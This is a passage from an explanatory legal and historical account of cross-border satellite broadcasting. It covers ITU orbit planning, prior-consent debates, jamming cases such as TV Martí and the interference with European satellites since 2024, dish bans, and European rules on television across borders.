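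There were few good orbital positions to share. Two satellites that use the same frequency to serve the same area must be far enough apart that a viewer's dish can receive one without interference from the other. In 1977 the planners settled on a spacing of six degrees, which allows sixty positions around the equator, only some of which are visible from any one country. Jakhu notes that the shortage could be most serious over Africa and the Americas, where the same positions suit many countries. Some rich countries were worried too. A Canadian study in 1967 warned that if Canada gave up its part of the orbit to the United States, "this territory could be lost for ever".

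Developing countries raised the problem at ITU conferences in 1963 and 1971. The 1971 conference resolved that registration should not give any country permanent priority, but this was only a recommendation. In 1973 members made the principle a legal duty in Article 33 of the ITU Convention. The article describes radio frequencies and the geostationary orbit as "limited natural resources" and requires members to use them economically, so that countries may have equitable access "according to their needs and the technical facilities at their disposal".

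This last phrase was a poor fit for countries that had no technical facilities, and the members later replaced it. The Radio Regulations now in force, which the Dutch government publishes as the ITU's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023), refer instead to "the special needs of the developing countries" and to the geographical situation of particular countries.

Some equatorial states did not want to rely on the ITU. In 1976 they issued the Bogotá Declaration, claiming sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territories. The claim conflicted with the Outer Space Treaty, which prohibits states from appropriating outer space. Jakhu rejects the claim for this reason, but he thinks the states' fear of losing the chance to use the orbit was legitimate.

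### The Geneva plan of 1977

The ITU's conference on satellite broadcasting met in Geneva from 10 January to 13 February 1977. It produced a plan for the frequencies around 12 gigahertz that assigned channels and an orbital position in advance to each state in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania. States without satellites received these too, as did states that had not sent a delegation. Most European countries got five channels each.

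This advance allotment removed the advantage of arriving first. The preamble to the conference's final acts refers to the equal rights of all countries, large and small. But countries still had to pay for their own satellites. Doyle estimated in 1981 that a single broadcasting satellite would cost between $100 million and $200 million to build, launch and control, and he thought most governments would do better to spend the money on farming, schools or electricity. Most African states never launched a satellite to use the places allotted to them.

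The plan also made it very hard to broadcast deliberately to another country. Each entry fixed the satellite's position, its channels, its power, and the centre and shape of its beam. Most beams covered one country as closely as engineers could manage, so the planners could give the same channel to several countries that were far enough apart. If France had turned its beam towards Poland, it would have departed from its entry and might have interfered with another state's use of the channel. France could change its entry only with the agreement of the states whose channels the change would disrupt.

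According to Jakhu, the conference allowed international broadcasting in only three cases: a satellite for the Arab states, one for the Nordic countries, and a Vatican service covering the whole of Italy. Two countries that wanted to share a service outside these cases had to agree on how to use their national beams.

The Americas were not part of the plan. The United States preferred first come, first served, but by 1980 it was giving up this policy because most countries in the region wanted a plan. A regional conference adopted one in 1983. In 1996, MCI agreed to pay $682 million for one of the orbital positions that the 1983 plan had given to the United States, so a place in a plan could be worth a great deal to a country with a rich market.

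### Did the radio rules recognise prior consent?

In a working paper of April 1977, when the plan was two months old, Britain argued that the UN could stop drafting principles. It said that a state that aimed its television at another country without consent would now violate its ITU obligations, and that the technical restrictions made such a broadcast practically impossible anyway.

Jakhu agrees with the majority that the ITU's rules were not enough. They gave states a technical basis for satellite broadcasting but did not settle when a foreign service could begin or what it could show. Malanczuk adds that the ITU's task is to prevent interference with radio services, and that settling wider questions would have exceeded its powers.

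When Britain, the United States and West Germany signed the final acts of the Geneva conference, they declared that signing did not mean they recognised prior consent. They considered the ITU's rules technical, with no bearing on the claim to a free flow of information. In their view, No. 428A required a state to get its neighbour's agreement only to protect national broadcasts from interference.

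This reading fits the ITU's mandate and has some support in the text, which is about radiation and does not mention programmes or audiences. But it does not explain the agreement clause well. If interference were the only concern, a broadcaster would need the agreement of states that use the same frequencies. No. 428A instead requires the agreement of any country whose territory the signal covers, even one with no satellite or television service to disturb. Jakhu concludes that the rule and the plan together made international satellite broadcasting impossible without the receiving state's prior consent.

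Jakhu is right about the practical effect in the planned band, and Malanczuk agrees that the restriction remained binding despite the Western declarations. Yet the declarations did more than save face. A general principle of consent would have applied to every satellite on every frequency, and perhaps to other media, whereas a technical rule applied only to the service and frequencies for which the ITU had written it. This difference became important within about a decade.

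### How a national channel gained a foreign audience

The ITU reported to the UN committee in 1977 that the plan had reduced spillover to a minimum. It expected viewers to find foreign satellite channels harder to receive than foreign channels from ordinary transmitters. This forecast depended on the home equipment of the time.

The planners assumed that a household would use a dish about 90 centimetres wide. At the edge of a country's beam they wanted a signal of −103 decibels relative to one watt per square metre, which is about 50 trillionths of a watt on each square metre of ground. A loss of 3 decibels halves the power, and a loss of 10 leaves a tenth of it. The planners also assumed a receiver that was poor by later standards. Every receiver adds noise, which engineers express as a temperature, and the planned figures for the dish and receiver imply about 1,800 kelvin.

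In the plan's standard model, a satellite's signal weakens away from the centre of its beam by 12(φ/φ₀)² decibels, where φ is the angle from the centre and φ₀ is the beam's width. At the planned edge, φ is half of φ₀, so the loss is 3 decibels.

The beam of a two-metre satellite antenna covers a circle about 550 kilometres across directly below the satellite. By about 1990 a good home receiver added noise of roughly 200 kelvin, a ninth of what the planners had assumed, so with the same dish it could use a signal nine times weaker, or 9.5 decibels lower. The signal at the planned edge was 3 decibels below the centre of the beam, so the usable signal could now fall to 12.5 decibels below the centre. Setting 12(φ/φ₀)² equal to 12.5 gives an angle of 1.02φ₀, about twice the angle at the planned edge.

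| Home equipment | Lowest usable signal, compared with the beam's centre | Distance from the centre | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cm dish, receiver assumed in 1977 | −3 dB | about 275 km | about 240,000 km² |
| 90 cm dish, good receiver of about 1990 | −12.5 dB | about 560 km | nearly 1 million km² |
| 180 cm dish, good receiver of about 1990 | −18.5 dB | about 680 km | about 1.4 million km² |

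So the area in which people could watch the channel grew about fourfold, although the satellite had not changed. The real increase was smaller in some places, because at the outer edge other countries' satellites on the same channel interfered with the picture and viewers lost it more easily in heavy rain. The calculation still shows how the European Commission could expect in 1983 that national satellites might have more potential viewers abroad than at home.

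The effect was strongest for small countries. The narrowest beam in the plan was 0.6 degrees wide, which at Luxembourg's latitude covers a circle about 400 kilometres across, nearly five times the length of the country. Even with the equipment of 1977, most of the people who could receive Luxembourg's planned channels lived in other countries. The plan also placed Luxembourg's satellite at 19 degrees west with those of France, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Austria and Switzerland, so a dish in Cologne aimed at the German satellite was also aimed at those of the other seven countries.

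### Television moved to other frequencies

Better receivers also undermined the reason for the plan's high power. Inside the national beam, a receiver nine times more sensitive could work with a dish a third as wide at the same power, or with a medium-sized dish and a much weaker satellite. The ITU now protects satellite television dishes as small as 30 centimetres from certain kinds of interference.

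The French and German satellites that followed the plan, launched between 1987 and 1990, used transmitters of about 230 watts per channel, which left room for only four or five channels on each satellite. In December 1988 a Luxembourg company launched Astra 1A, which carried sixteen channels at 45 watts each. Its signal on the ground was roughly a sixth as strong as the planners of 1977 had specified, but a 60-centimetre dish could receive it across much of western Europe. Doyle had predicted that direct broadcasting would remain uneconomic in most countries, and he was largely right about the expensive satellites he had in mind.

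Astra transmitted between 11.2 and 11.45 gigahertz, just below the planned band. The ITU had set aside those frequencies for the fixed-satellite service, which connects ground stations at fixed points, such as telephone exchanges. The Radio Regulations define a separate broadcasting-satellite service, whose signals are "intended for direct reception by the general public". No. 23.13 and the Geneva plan apply only to the broadcasting-satellite service, so a company that registered its satellite in the fixed-satellite service had to avoid interfering with other systems but did not have to keep its beam within one country.

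An objecting government could have argued that a satellite registered in the fixed-satellite service was a broadcasting satellite if millions of households watched its channels. But operators could point to the definition of the fixed-satellite service, which allows ground stations at "any fixed point within specified areas", and a dish bolted to a wall is at a fixed point. In 2000 an ITU conference adopted a resolution on the use of fixed-satellite systems for direct-to-home television, a practice that was by then more than ten years old.

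In Britain the two approaches competed directly. British Satellite Broadcasting used the channels the plan had given Britain, while Sky Television rented space on Astra. Sky started first, in February 1989. After heavy losses, the two companies merged in November 1990 and the merged company continued on Astra. In Asia, STAR TV used AsiaSat-1, which transmitted at around 4 gigahertz, also in the fixed-satellite service. The plan and the rule on radiation therefore did not cover the satellites that carried most international channels.

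### Removing a country from a service area

The planned band remained in use, and operators could add satellites to a list alongside the plan if the additions did not disturb the plan's entries. The territory a satellite system is officially registered to serve is its service area, and some of the added satellites had service areas covering many countries. In 2000 governments gave states the right to have their territory removed from a service area. The new provisions, Nos. 23.13A to 23.13C, appear in the ITU's *Final Acts of the World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC-2000)* (2000) and took effect on 1 January 2002.

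The first provision deals with consent. If the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, which processes satellite registrations, learns of a written agreement between the states, it records the agreement with the satellite's entry. The other two deal with objections, and the procedure depends on when a government objects.

After the Bureau publishes the details of a planned satellite, governments have four months to complain that the designers have not used all technical means to reduce radiation over their territory. The Bureau then asks the two governments to settle the matter, and either can request a technical study. If they still disagree, the Bureau deletes the objecting state's territory from the service area. After the four months, a state only has to object to remaining in the service area, and the Bureau must delete its territory. The state does not have to give a reason, and the provision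 sets no final deadline for objecting.

This comes closer to a right of refusal than anything in the original rule, but its effect is limited. Under the ITU's *Rules of Procedure* (2025), the Bureau removes the territory from its records. For satellites on the list, it also removes the test points there, which are the places for which it calculates interference. The operator then has no right to protected reception in that country, so if a local transmitter disrupts reception, the operator's government cannot complain to the ITU on behalf of those viewers.

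Deleting a country from the service area does not oblige the operator to switch off or redirect the beam. The Bureau must carry out the deletion "without adversely affecting the rest of the service area", and a beam that serves the neighbouring countries will usually still cover the excluded one, so people there can still watch if they have a dish. The general duty in No. 23.13 to reduce radiation still applies, but when two governments disagree about whether a designer has met it, deletion is the only remedy in the new provisions.

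A state can therefore use the procedure to keep frequencies free for its own services and to record its objection, but the procedure does little to keep foreign programmes out. African states nevertheless proposed extending it in *Appendix 30A (Rev.WRC‑23)*, a draft for the ITU's 2023 conference. Under their proposal, a country could object at any time to being in the service area of the links that carry programmes up to a satellite, even after the ITU had added the satellite to its list.

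The exclusion procedure covers television satellites in the broadcasting-satellite service. It does not apply to sound broadcasting or to the fixed-satellite service, so China and Malaysia could not have used it against STAR TV even if it had existed in 1991.

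## What could a state do about a broadcast it did not want?

A receiving state could jam a foreign broadcast or ban the equipment needed to receive it. Both measures made foreign broadcasts harder to get, but many people in large countries got around them, and jamming a satellite also cut off viewers in countries that had no part in the dispute. A government could also ask the sending state to stop the broadcast, and from 1938 some governments could rely on a treaty when they asked.

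### The convention of 1936

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, responded to the radio propaganda of the 1930s with the International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace. States concluded the treaty in Geneva on 23 September 1936, and it took effect in April 1938.

The 1936 Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace required its parties to prohibit, and stop without delay, any broadcast from their territory that incited people in another party's territory to act against internal order or security there. They also had to prevent incitement to war, and broadcasts likely to harm international understanding by making statements the broadcaster knew or should have known were false. In a crisis, stations had to verify news about international relations. Governments had to write these duties into the charters or licences of independent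 broadcasters. If diplomacy failed, the parties could take a dispute to arbitration or to the Permanent Court of International Justice.

The convention therefore regulated what a broadcaster could say, which the ITU's rules never did. It did not require anyone's consent to a broadcast.

About twenty states had joined the convention by the outbreak of war, including Britain, France, India and Brazil. Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States stayed out, and the Soviet Union signed but did not ratify until 1983. The treaty therefore did not bind the governments whose propaganda worried the others most. Its terms were also vague. A programme that encouraged a strike might count as incitement against internal order, and each government was the first to decide whether its own stations had broken the rules.

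In 1954 the UN General Assembly proposed a protocol that would have transferred the League's functions to the UN and prohibited parties from interfering with the reception of foreign radio on their territory. The protocol never took effect. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention, it reserved the right to take any measures to protect its interests if other states broke the rules. Between 1982 and 1985 the Netherlands, France, Britain and Australia withdrew, probably because they feared that Moscow would use the convention to justify jamming their stations. The treaty still binds its remaining parties, but no international court has applied it.

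### How jamming works

A state could jam a broadcast by transmitting noise on the same frequency, so that receivers picked up both. Short-wave signals bounce off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, and come down hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. A government can use this effect to jam a whole region, but the noise also reaches neighbouring countries and disturbs other stations near that frequency. Smaller transmitters inside cities cause less interference elsewhere, but each covers only its surroundings.

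The Soviet Union used both methods from 1948. In 1958 Leonid Ilyichev, a senior propaganda official, told the Communist Party's leaders that the country had well over a thousand jamming transmitters, but that people could still hear foreign stations almost everywhere outside the centres of Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and Riga.

A government can jam satellite television near the viewers' homes or at the satellite. The satellite's signal is very weak when it reaches the ground, about 50 trillionths of a watt per square metre at the edge of a beam in the 1977 plan. But a viewer's dish points at the sky and picks up only about a ten-thousandth as much from other directions, so a jammer on the ground must deliver about half a millionth of a watt per square metre to match the satellite's signal. Since a transmitter of power P delivers P/4πd² at a distance d, this takes about 160 watts at five kilometres.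 Hills and buildings block the jamming signal, so a government needs many transmitters to cover a city, but little of the signal crosses a border.

A state can jam a satellite with only one ground station. The station transmits on the broadcaster's uplink frequency, and the satellite's transponder amplifies both signals and sends them back down. With a common type of digital television signal, noise about a fifth as strong as the programme is enough to break the picture. A jamming signal about five times as strong as the broadcaster's can replace the programme with the jammer's own.

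According to the ITU's *Minutes of the 96th meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2024), Luxembourg estimated that interference with one of its services required an effective power of more than 90 decibel-watts, or a billion watts. Effective power includes the antenna's concentration of the signal. A nine-metre dish at 18 gigahertz concentrates the power about 1.7 million times, so the transmitter needs only about 600 watts. Many ordinary satellite ground stations have such equipment. But the interference cuts off everyone who watches a channel on the affected transponder, wherever they live.

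### Is jamming lawful inside a state's own territory?

Article 45 of the ITU's Constitution prohibits stations from causing harmful interference to other members' radio services. No. 15.1 of the Radio Regulations also prohibits unnecessary transmissions and "false or misleading signals", so it covers jamming with plain noise as well as with a substituted programme. Jakhu notes in *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements* that the Regulations define harmful interference as something that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a service "operating in accordance with Radio Regulations". A broadcast that itself breaks the Regulations therefore has a much weaker claim to protection.

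Governments that jam usually argue that they may do as they like with radio waves over their own territory. An early version of this argument dates from 1906, when the Institute of International Law, a private body of scholars, declared that the air was free but that a state could oppose the passage of radio waves over its territory as far as its security required. Article 34 of the ITU's Constitution gives the argument some support, since it lets members cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws. But it is doubtful that a broadcast to the general public is a private telecommunication, or that a power to cut a connection includes a power to transmit noise.

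In resolution 424 (V) of 14 December 1950, the General Assembly condemned the practice of stopping a country's own people from hearing foreign radio as a denial of the right to be informed. It asked governments to refrain from this, and also from broadcasts that unfairly attacked or slandered other peoples. Like the 1982 principles on satellite television, the resolution is a recommendation. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has since supplied a binding rule for the Covenant's parties, and a government that jams everything a station broadcasts would find it hard to show that this is necessary, as the article requires.

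If a broadcast breaks the ITU's rules, a state can jam it within its own territory without breaking those rules, but the jamming can still violate the listeners' rights. Jamming a satellite is harder to defend because, even if the jamming transmitter is on the state's own territory, the interference occurs in space and affects reception in every country the transponder serves.

### TV Martí

On 27 March 1990 the United States began TV Martí, a television service for Cuba. The programmes originated in Washington and were sent to Cuba by a 10,000-watt transmitter on a balloon tethered three to four kilometres above Cudjoe Key, Florida, not by satellite. *The DBS Declaration of 1982* (Castro Villalobos, 1994) reports that the station broadcast on channel 13 in the early morning, when no Cuban station was using the channel.

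Cuba jammed the broadcast from the first day with transmitters on land. When the picture got through in areas around Havana, Cuba sent ships and then helicopters with jamming equipment to those areas. Castro Villalobos, a Mexican diplomat, judged that Cuba blocked the signal quickly and fairly easily, though at some cost to a poor economy.

Cuba based its legal case partly on the 1906 declaration and the 1982 principles, a rare instance of a government invoking those principles against a particular broadcaster. The principles concern satellites, so they did not cover a broadcast from a balloon. Cuba also cited the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which neither country had ratified at the time. Its claim under the ITU's rules was much stronger. Television from ground transmitters should in principle serve only the broadcaster's own country, and channel 13 belonged to Cuban stations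 in Cuba. The American bill that provided for TV Martí required the service to comply with the ITU's rules and the US regulator to order it off the air if it did not.

The ITU's findings came years later. Its Radio Regulations Board, twelve elected experts who apply the Regulations to disputes between states, found in December 2004 that American transmissions on 213 megahertz were causing harmful interference to Cuban services. From September 2006 it also asked the United States to end interference on 509 megahertz, and it repeated its conclusions in March 2009 and March 2010. Cuba listed these findings for the UN in 2010, in a document that the Cyber Policy Portal reproduces.

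By then the United States was also broadcasting from aircraft. In November 2007 an ITU conference concluded that a station on an aircraft did not conform to the Regulations if it was "transmitting solely to the territory of another administration without its agreement". This in effect required the receiving state's consent to such broadcasts, and the United States took part in the conference.

Cuba's account is partisan, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, confirmed its main points in January 2009. The GAO reported that the ITU had found harmful interference in 2004 and 2006 and that the State Department had taken no action. It also cited telephone surveys in which fewer than 2 percent of Cubans said they had tuned in to Radio or TV Martí in the past week. The true figure was probably higher, because Cubans had good reason not to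 admit this to a caller. Still, Cuba's jamming reduced the television audience far more than the ITU's findings did. The flights ended in 2013 because of American budget cuts.

### Interference with European satellites since 2024

In March 2024 Sweden, Luxembourg and France began to report interference with television satellites above Europe. Most of the affected transponders carried Ukrainian television and radio. The interference either drowned out the programmes with a strong signal without content or replaced them with other pictures. On 28 March and 17 April, viewers in the Netherlands saw Russian-language war footage on several channels, including some for children. Ukraine counted at least eleven cases up to 9 May, affecting 37 programmes.

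An operator can locate a jammer by comparing the times and frequencies at which its signal reaches two neighbouring satellites. Two operators did this separately and reached similar results, placing the transmitters around Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka. According to Space Intel Report's coverage of the ITU Radio Regulations Board, the operators were Eutelsat and SES, and both blamed Russia.

Russia told France that its monitoring had found no emissions that could cause the interference. But in a late submission to the Board, it complained that unnamed attackers had been replacing programmes on its own satellites since February 2022 and that this had required "drastic solutions". It also said it would remove illegal content from its territory by all available means. One Board member, Beaumier, thought this came close to admitting the use of high-power signals.

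At its meeting in June 2024 the Board condemned the interference "in the strictest terms" as a direct breach of No. 15.1. One member, Azzouz, doubted that it was deliberate, but the evidence was strong, because the interference followed the targeted channels from one transponder to another, which faulty equipment does not do. The Board was more careful about the source, writing that the signals "seemed to originate" in the places the operators had identified. It asked Russia to stop any deliberate interference at once and to report on its investigation, and asked the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau to bring the governments together.

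By the Board's meeting a year later, in July 2025, Sweden had reported no further interference since March on the 18-gigahertz links that carry programmes up to its television satellites. Interference at 13 and 14 gigahertz continued, and the ITU recorded that it came from Pionersky in the Kaliningrad region and from Sevastopol in Crimea. Russia had held one meeting with Sweden and none with Luxembourg. Russia now suggested that military radio equipment might be the cause. This could be the start of a legal defence, because the ITU's Constitution leaves states largely free in their use of military radio, although it still asks armed forces to prevent harmful interference as far as possible.

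Russia also refused further meetings until other UN bodies had dealt with its complaint about the three countries' use of civilian satellites. The Board answered that a state cannot make its treaty obligations depend on a matter outside the ITU. The Board agreed to publish the case on a dedicated web page, which it had declined to do in 2024.

Russia has since brought its own complaint about signals from Ukraine that disrupted television on its Yamal satellites. In November 2025, according to the ITU, the Board invited Russia to check whether the cases had been resolved and to send its latest reports of interference, and invited Ukraine to investigate and act if the interference continued. In July 2026 the Board urged Ukraine to comply with No. 15.1 and Article 45, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). The same rules thus protect Russian and Ukrainian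 channels, whatever they broadcast.

Publication is close to the strongest measure available to the Board. Jakhu explains that the Board's recommendations in interference disputes are not binding and that the ITU has no power to impose sanctions. States may go to arbitration, but none had done so when he wrote, around 2010. By then, 64 states had accepted a protocol that makes arbitration compulsory between them, including Sweden, Luxembourg and the Netherlands but not Russia, France, Ukraine, the United States or Cuba.

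The Board can do more when both governments cooperate. Britain had complained for years about interference with its short-wave broadcasts and suspected that it came from China. China investigated and found no source on its territory. After both countries monitored the remaining frequency, Britain reported no interference on it from 26 March 2026. The Board thanked both governments without deciding who was responsible.

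### Bans on satellite dishes

A government that cannot stop a signal can try to stop people from receiving it. Iran announced a ban on satellite dishes in 1994 and ordered the police to seize those already in use. Castro Villalobos cites estimates that the country had about 50,000 receivers at the time and half a million viewers, who could watch some twenty foreign channels. Parliament passed the ban into law soon afterwards.

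In July 2016, after more than twenty years of raids, the Basij militia destroyed 100,000 dishes and receivers in a public ceremony. That month the culture minister, Ali Jannati, said that about 70 percent of Iranians were breaking the law against them and that it needed reform. As a supporter of reform, he had a reason to stress the law's failure, but even half that share would have been many times the 1994 audience.

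Saudi Arabia also banned dishes in 1994, after about 20,000 had entered the country around the time of the Gulf War. Anyone who imported or made them risked a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 riyals, and the information ministry was to build a cable network that would carry only acceptable programmes. The government seldom enforced the ban, and satellite became the usual way Saudis watched television. The Middle East Broadcasting Center, which started in London in 1991 under Saudi owners with ties to the royal family, was among the most popular channels.

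Both governments struggled to enforce their bans because dishes became smaller and cheaper, smugglers could bring them in, and a family could hide one behind a wall. Singapore had more success with its ban, but it is a small island where most people live in public housing, and from the 1990s it offered them foreign channels by cable. Qatar banned private reception partly to win customers for its own cable network, which charged high prices for twelve channels.

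### Autronic v Switzerland

In May 1990 the European Court of Human Rights decided a case about reception by satellite dish. Autronic, a Zurich company that sold home electronics, had wanted to demonstrate a dish at a trade fair in 1982 by showing Soviet television from a Soviet telecommunications satellite. Swiss officials held that ITU rules on the secrecy of telecommunications required the consent of the Soviet Union, the sending state. The Soviet embassy had agreed to an earlier demonstration but did not answer this time, so the officials refused permission.

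The Court ruled against Switzerland by 16 votes to 2. It held that Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, covers the means of receiving information as well as its content, because restricting the means necessarily restricts the right to receive information. It also held that a company selling satellite dishes could rely on the article. The Court accepted that preventing disorder in telecommunications and protecting confidential messages were legitimate aims, but the Soviet Union broadcast the programmes unencrypted for its general public, so receiving them could not reveal any secret.

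The judgment makes a general ban on dishes very hard to defend, though a European state can still restrict a particular programme for a good reason. In 2008 the Court applied the same principle in a case from Sweden, where a landlord had evicted an Iraqi family for refusing to take down a dish. It found that the Swedish courts had given too little weight to the family's interest in receiving programmes from their home region. Saudi Arabia and Iran are outside the Court's jurisdiction, although Iran is a party to the Covenant.

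### Which measures lasted

Cuba's jamming of TV Martí was the most successful of these measures. It lasted 23 years because conditions were unusually favourable, with a single foreign station sending a weak signal to an island on a channel that Cuban transmitters could easily cover. The Soviet Union jammed foreign radio for about forty years, with pauses, but it had to run a huge network to do so, and most of the country could still listen. It stopped jamming the BBC in January 1987 and Radio Liberty, the American-funded station it disliked most, in November 1988.

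The interference with European satellites reached its targets at much lower cost to whoever caused it, but on many channels it lasted only minutes or hours at a time, and it also disrupted Dutch children's programmes. Dish bans leave other countries' services alone and burden only the people who live under them, through fines, seizures and searches. Iran has imposed these penalties for decades while its audience for foreign television has grown.

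## How did Europe agree on television across borders?

In 1989, Western European governments adopted two binding texts that set a short list of rules for all television. Each country would enforce the rules on the channels based there, and in return every other country had to let those channels in. None of the twelve countries then in the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, had voted for the UN's 1982 principles on satellite television.

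### The two texts of 1989

The Council of Europe's *European Convention on Transfrontier Television* (1989) opened for signature on 5 May. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its members include Turkey, Norway and Switzerland. On 3 October ministers in the Council of the European Communities adopted *Council Directive 89/552/EEC* (1989), known as the Television without Frontiers Directive. EU members apply the EU's rules to one another, so the convention matters mainly between the EU and its neighbours.

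Both texts follow the country-of-origin rule, under which the state where a provider is established supervises its service and other states must let the service in. The Community needed common standards to make this work. In 1974 its Court of Justice had held that a television broadcast is a service, so the founding treaty's rules on free movement protected it. But in 1980 the Court let Belgium apply its ban on television advertising to foreign channels on Belgian cable, because the Community had no common rules on advertising. Any country could therefore use its own rules to keep out its neighbours' programmes.

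The directive's standards were modest. Spot advertising could take up at most 15 percent of a channel's daily airtime and 20 percent of any hour, and channels could not advertise tobacco or prescription medicines. They could not incite hatred on grounds of race, sex, religion or nationality, or show programmes that might seriously harm minors, such as pornography or gratuitous violence. They had to give most of their airtime to European works "where practicable". Unlike the Soviet draft of 1972, the directive did not forbid programmes that undermined a country's culture or way of life. A state could set stricter standards, but only for broadcasters under its own jurisdiction.

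The current version of the directive is the European Union's *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2010), last substantially amended in 2018. It also covers on-demand video, whereas the 1989 text excluded services provided at an individual's request. A provider's home state is where it has its head office and takes its editorial decisions. If those are in different member states, its home is usually the one where its programme staff work. A provider with no such base in the EU comes under the member state whose uplink it uses or, if it uses no uplink in the EU, the one whose satellite capacity it uses. A Russian or Arab channel can therefore come under French supervision by renting capacity on a French satellite.

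### How a receiving state can suspend a channel

Under the 1989 directive, a government that wanted to suspend a foreign channel had to show that a broadcast "manifestly, seriously and gravely" infringed the article on minors and hatred. Too much advertising was not enough. The channel also had to have broken the same article at least twice in the previous twelve months. The government had to warn the broadcaster and the European Commission in writing that it would restrict the channel if this happened again, and consult the sending state and the Commission. If they found no settlement within fifteen days and the infringement persisted, the government could suspend the channel provisionally. The Commission could ask it to lift a suspension that broke Community law.

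Britain ran into these limits in 1993, when it wanted to stop Erotica Rendez-Vous, a pornographic channel that reached British homes from an uplink in France. Price explains that British officials could not ban the channel on their own and had to take the matter up with France, which might disagree about what harms a child. But Britain could make it a crime to market the channel and try to stop decoder sales.

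In 2018 the EU added new grounds for suspension and a faster procedure for the most serious ones:

| | 1989 directive | Current directive: hatred, minors, public health | Current directive: terrorism, public security | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier infringements in the past twelve months | Two | Two | One, or none in urgent cases | None |
| Wait before suspension | Fifteen days of consultation | One month of consultation | No fixed period | Two weeks for grave violations of certain rules, eight months for most others |
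| Review | Commission may ask the state to stop | Commission decides within three months | Commission decides within three months, or as soon as possible in urgent cases | Conciliation, then arbitration |

The receiving state must now also hear from the broadcaster. The Commission asks a joint body of the national regulators for an opinion before it decides. But the Commission still reviews a suspension only after the receiving state has imposed it. This gives a government some protection in an emergency, but a wrongly suspended channel may stay off the air for several months.

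The convention is looser in one respect, because a state can also suspend a channel for breaking most of the advertising rules. But it does not allow suspension for refusing a right of reply, showing too few European programmes, or unfair news coverage, which is probably the complaint governments make most often about foreign broadcasters.

### Moving to a lenient country

A company could also choose its supervisor by choosing where to set up. The Court of Justice limited this choice in 1994, when it allowed the Netherlands to treat TV10, a Luxembourg company that aimed its programmes at Dutch viewers, as a Dutch broadcaster because it had set up abroad to avoid Dutch rules. But the Court did not treat every foreign base as an evasion. Sweden banned television advertising aimed at children under twelve, and in 1997 the Court held that Sweden could not apply the ban to TV3, which broadcast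 to Swedes from London. The ban still applied to TV4, a competitor based in Sweden.

Critics of the country-of-origin rule say it favours large media groups because a small national station cannot easily move to London. Swedish cases support this criticism. Sweden prohibits alcohol advertising on television, and it asked the Commission for permission to act against British-licensed channels that showed such advertisements to Swedish viewers. The Commission refused in January 2018 because Sweden had not proved that the companies had set up in Britain to evade its law.

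Later that year the EU made evasion easier to prove. A state that has stricter rules and receives a channel aimed wholly or mostly at its territory first asks the home state to deal with the problem. The home state has two months to report the result. If the result is unsatisfactory, the receiving state can present evidence that reasonably supports the conclusion that the channel is evading its rules, and it no longer has to prove that the company intended to do so. It must also hear the company. Unlike a suspension for hatred, a measure against evasion needs the Commission's approval in advance, which normally takes up to three months.

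The convention's parties added a similar rule in 2002, but its procedure is much slower. The two governments negotiate for three months, a committee of the parties has six months to give an opinion, and the sending state then has six months to act. Arbitration begins only after these fifteen months, and the receiving state cannot take any measures until the arbitration ends.

Supporters of the country-of-origin rule reply that one licence for the whole EU helps small channels more than large ones, because a large company can afford a licence in every country. This is a fair point about channels whose viewers are scattered across Europe, but a single licence does not help a national station that loses advertising to a competitor abroad. Since 2018, member states have also been able to make providers that target their audiences from another EU country help fund European productions, in proportion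 to what the providers earn in the targeted country. Providers with a low turnover or a small audience are exempt.

### The Kurdish channels

Med TV, a satellite channel for Kurds in the Middle East and Europe, received a ten-year British licence in 1994 and made much of its programming in Belgium. Turkey considered it the media arm of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which was fighting the Turkish army. *Orbiting Hate?* (Price, 2010) describes how Turkey tried to stop people from buying and installing dishes that could receive the channel. When that failed, it lobbied European governments. State agencies controlled Eutelsat's transponders at the time, and Med TV repeatedly lost its place on them. In one case the Turkish foreign minister reportedly persuaded Slovakia to cancel a lease.

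Turkey had less success at first with the British licence. In February 1998 the Independent Television Commission, Britain's regulator for commercial television, fined Med TV about $150,000 for three breaches of its rules on impartiality. One was a forty-minute broadcast of a PKK rally without any context. In 1999 the regulator withdrew the licence. Its chairman defended this by saying that Britain should not be a platform for broadcasts that "incite people to violence", but Price points out that this argument was not in the decision, which was based on objectivity and impartiality. Through the British regulator, Turkey got a result it could not have achieved itself under the convention, which does not allow suspension for one-sided news. A successor, Medya TV, began broadcasting from Paris that summer, and the French authorities closed it in 2004.

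The next channel, Roj TV, broadcast under a Danish licence from 2004. Turkey complained to Denmark, whose broadcasting regulator examined the channel three times between 2005 and 2008, according to IRIS, a European legal newsletter. Each time the regulator found no incitement to hatred. In its view, the channel reported information and opinions, and its violent images showed real violence.

In 2008 Germany used its law on associations to ban Roj TV and its parent company from all activities on German territory. It argued that the programmes violated the German constitution's principle of international understanding by supporting the PKK's armed struggle and its recruitment of fighters. The companies replied that only Denmark could supervise them, and a German court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

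On 22 September 2011, the Court held that conduct like that described by the German court counted as incitement to hatred. Because the directive already covered incitement to hatred, only Denmark could decide whether Roj TV had committed it, and Germany could not block the channel on that ground. But a state could apply a general law, such as one on associations, if the law did not in practice prevent retransmission. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Germany cannot prevent the retransmission on its territory of programmes in Kurdish* (2011) explains that people in Germany could still watch Roj TV at home, but the company could not make programmes there or show them in a stadium.

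Denmark finally closed the channel under its criminal law. On 10 January 2012 a Copenhagen court convicted Roj TV of promoting terrorism and fined it 2.6 million kroner. The judges had watched about fifteen hours of programmes and found that the PKK had paid for much of the operation. They refused to take away the channel's licence because they thought the relevant article applied only to individuals.

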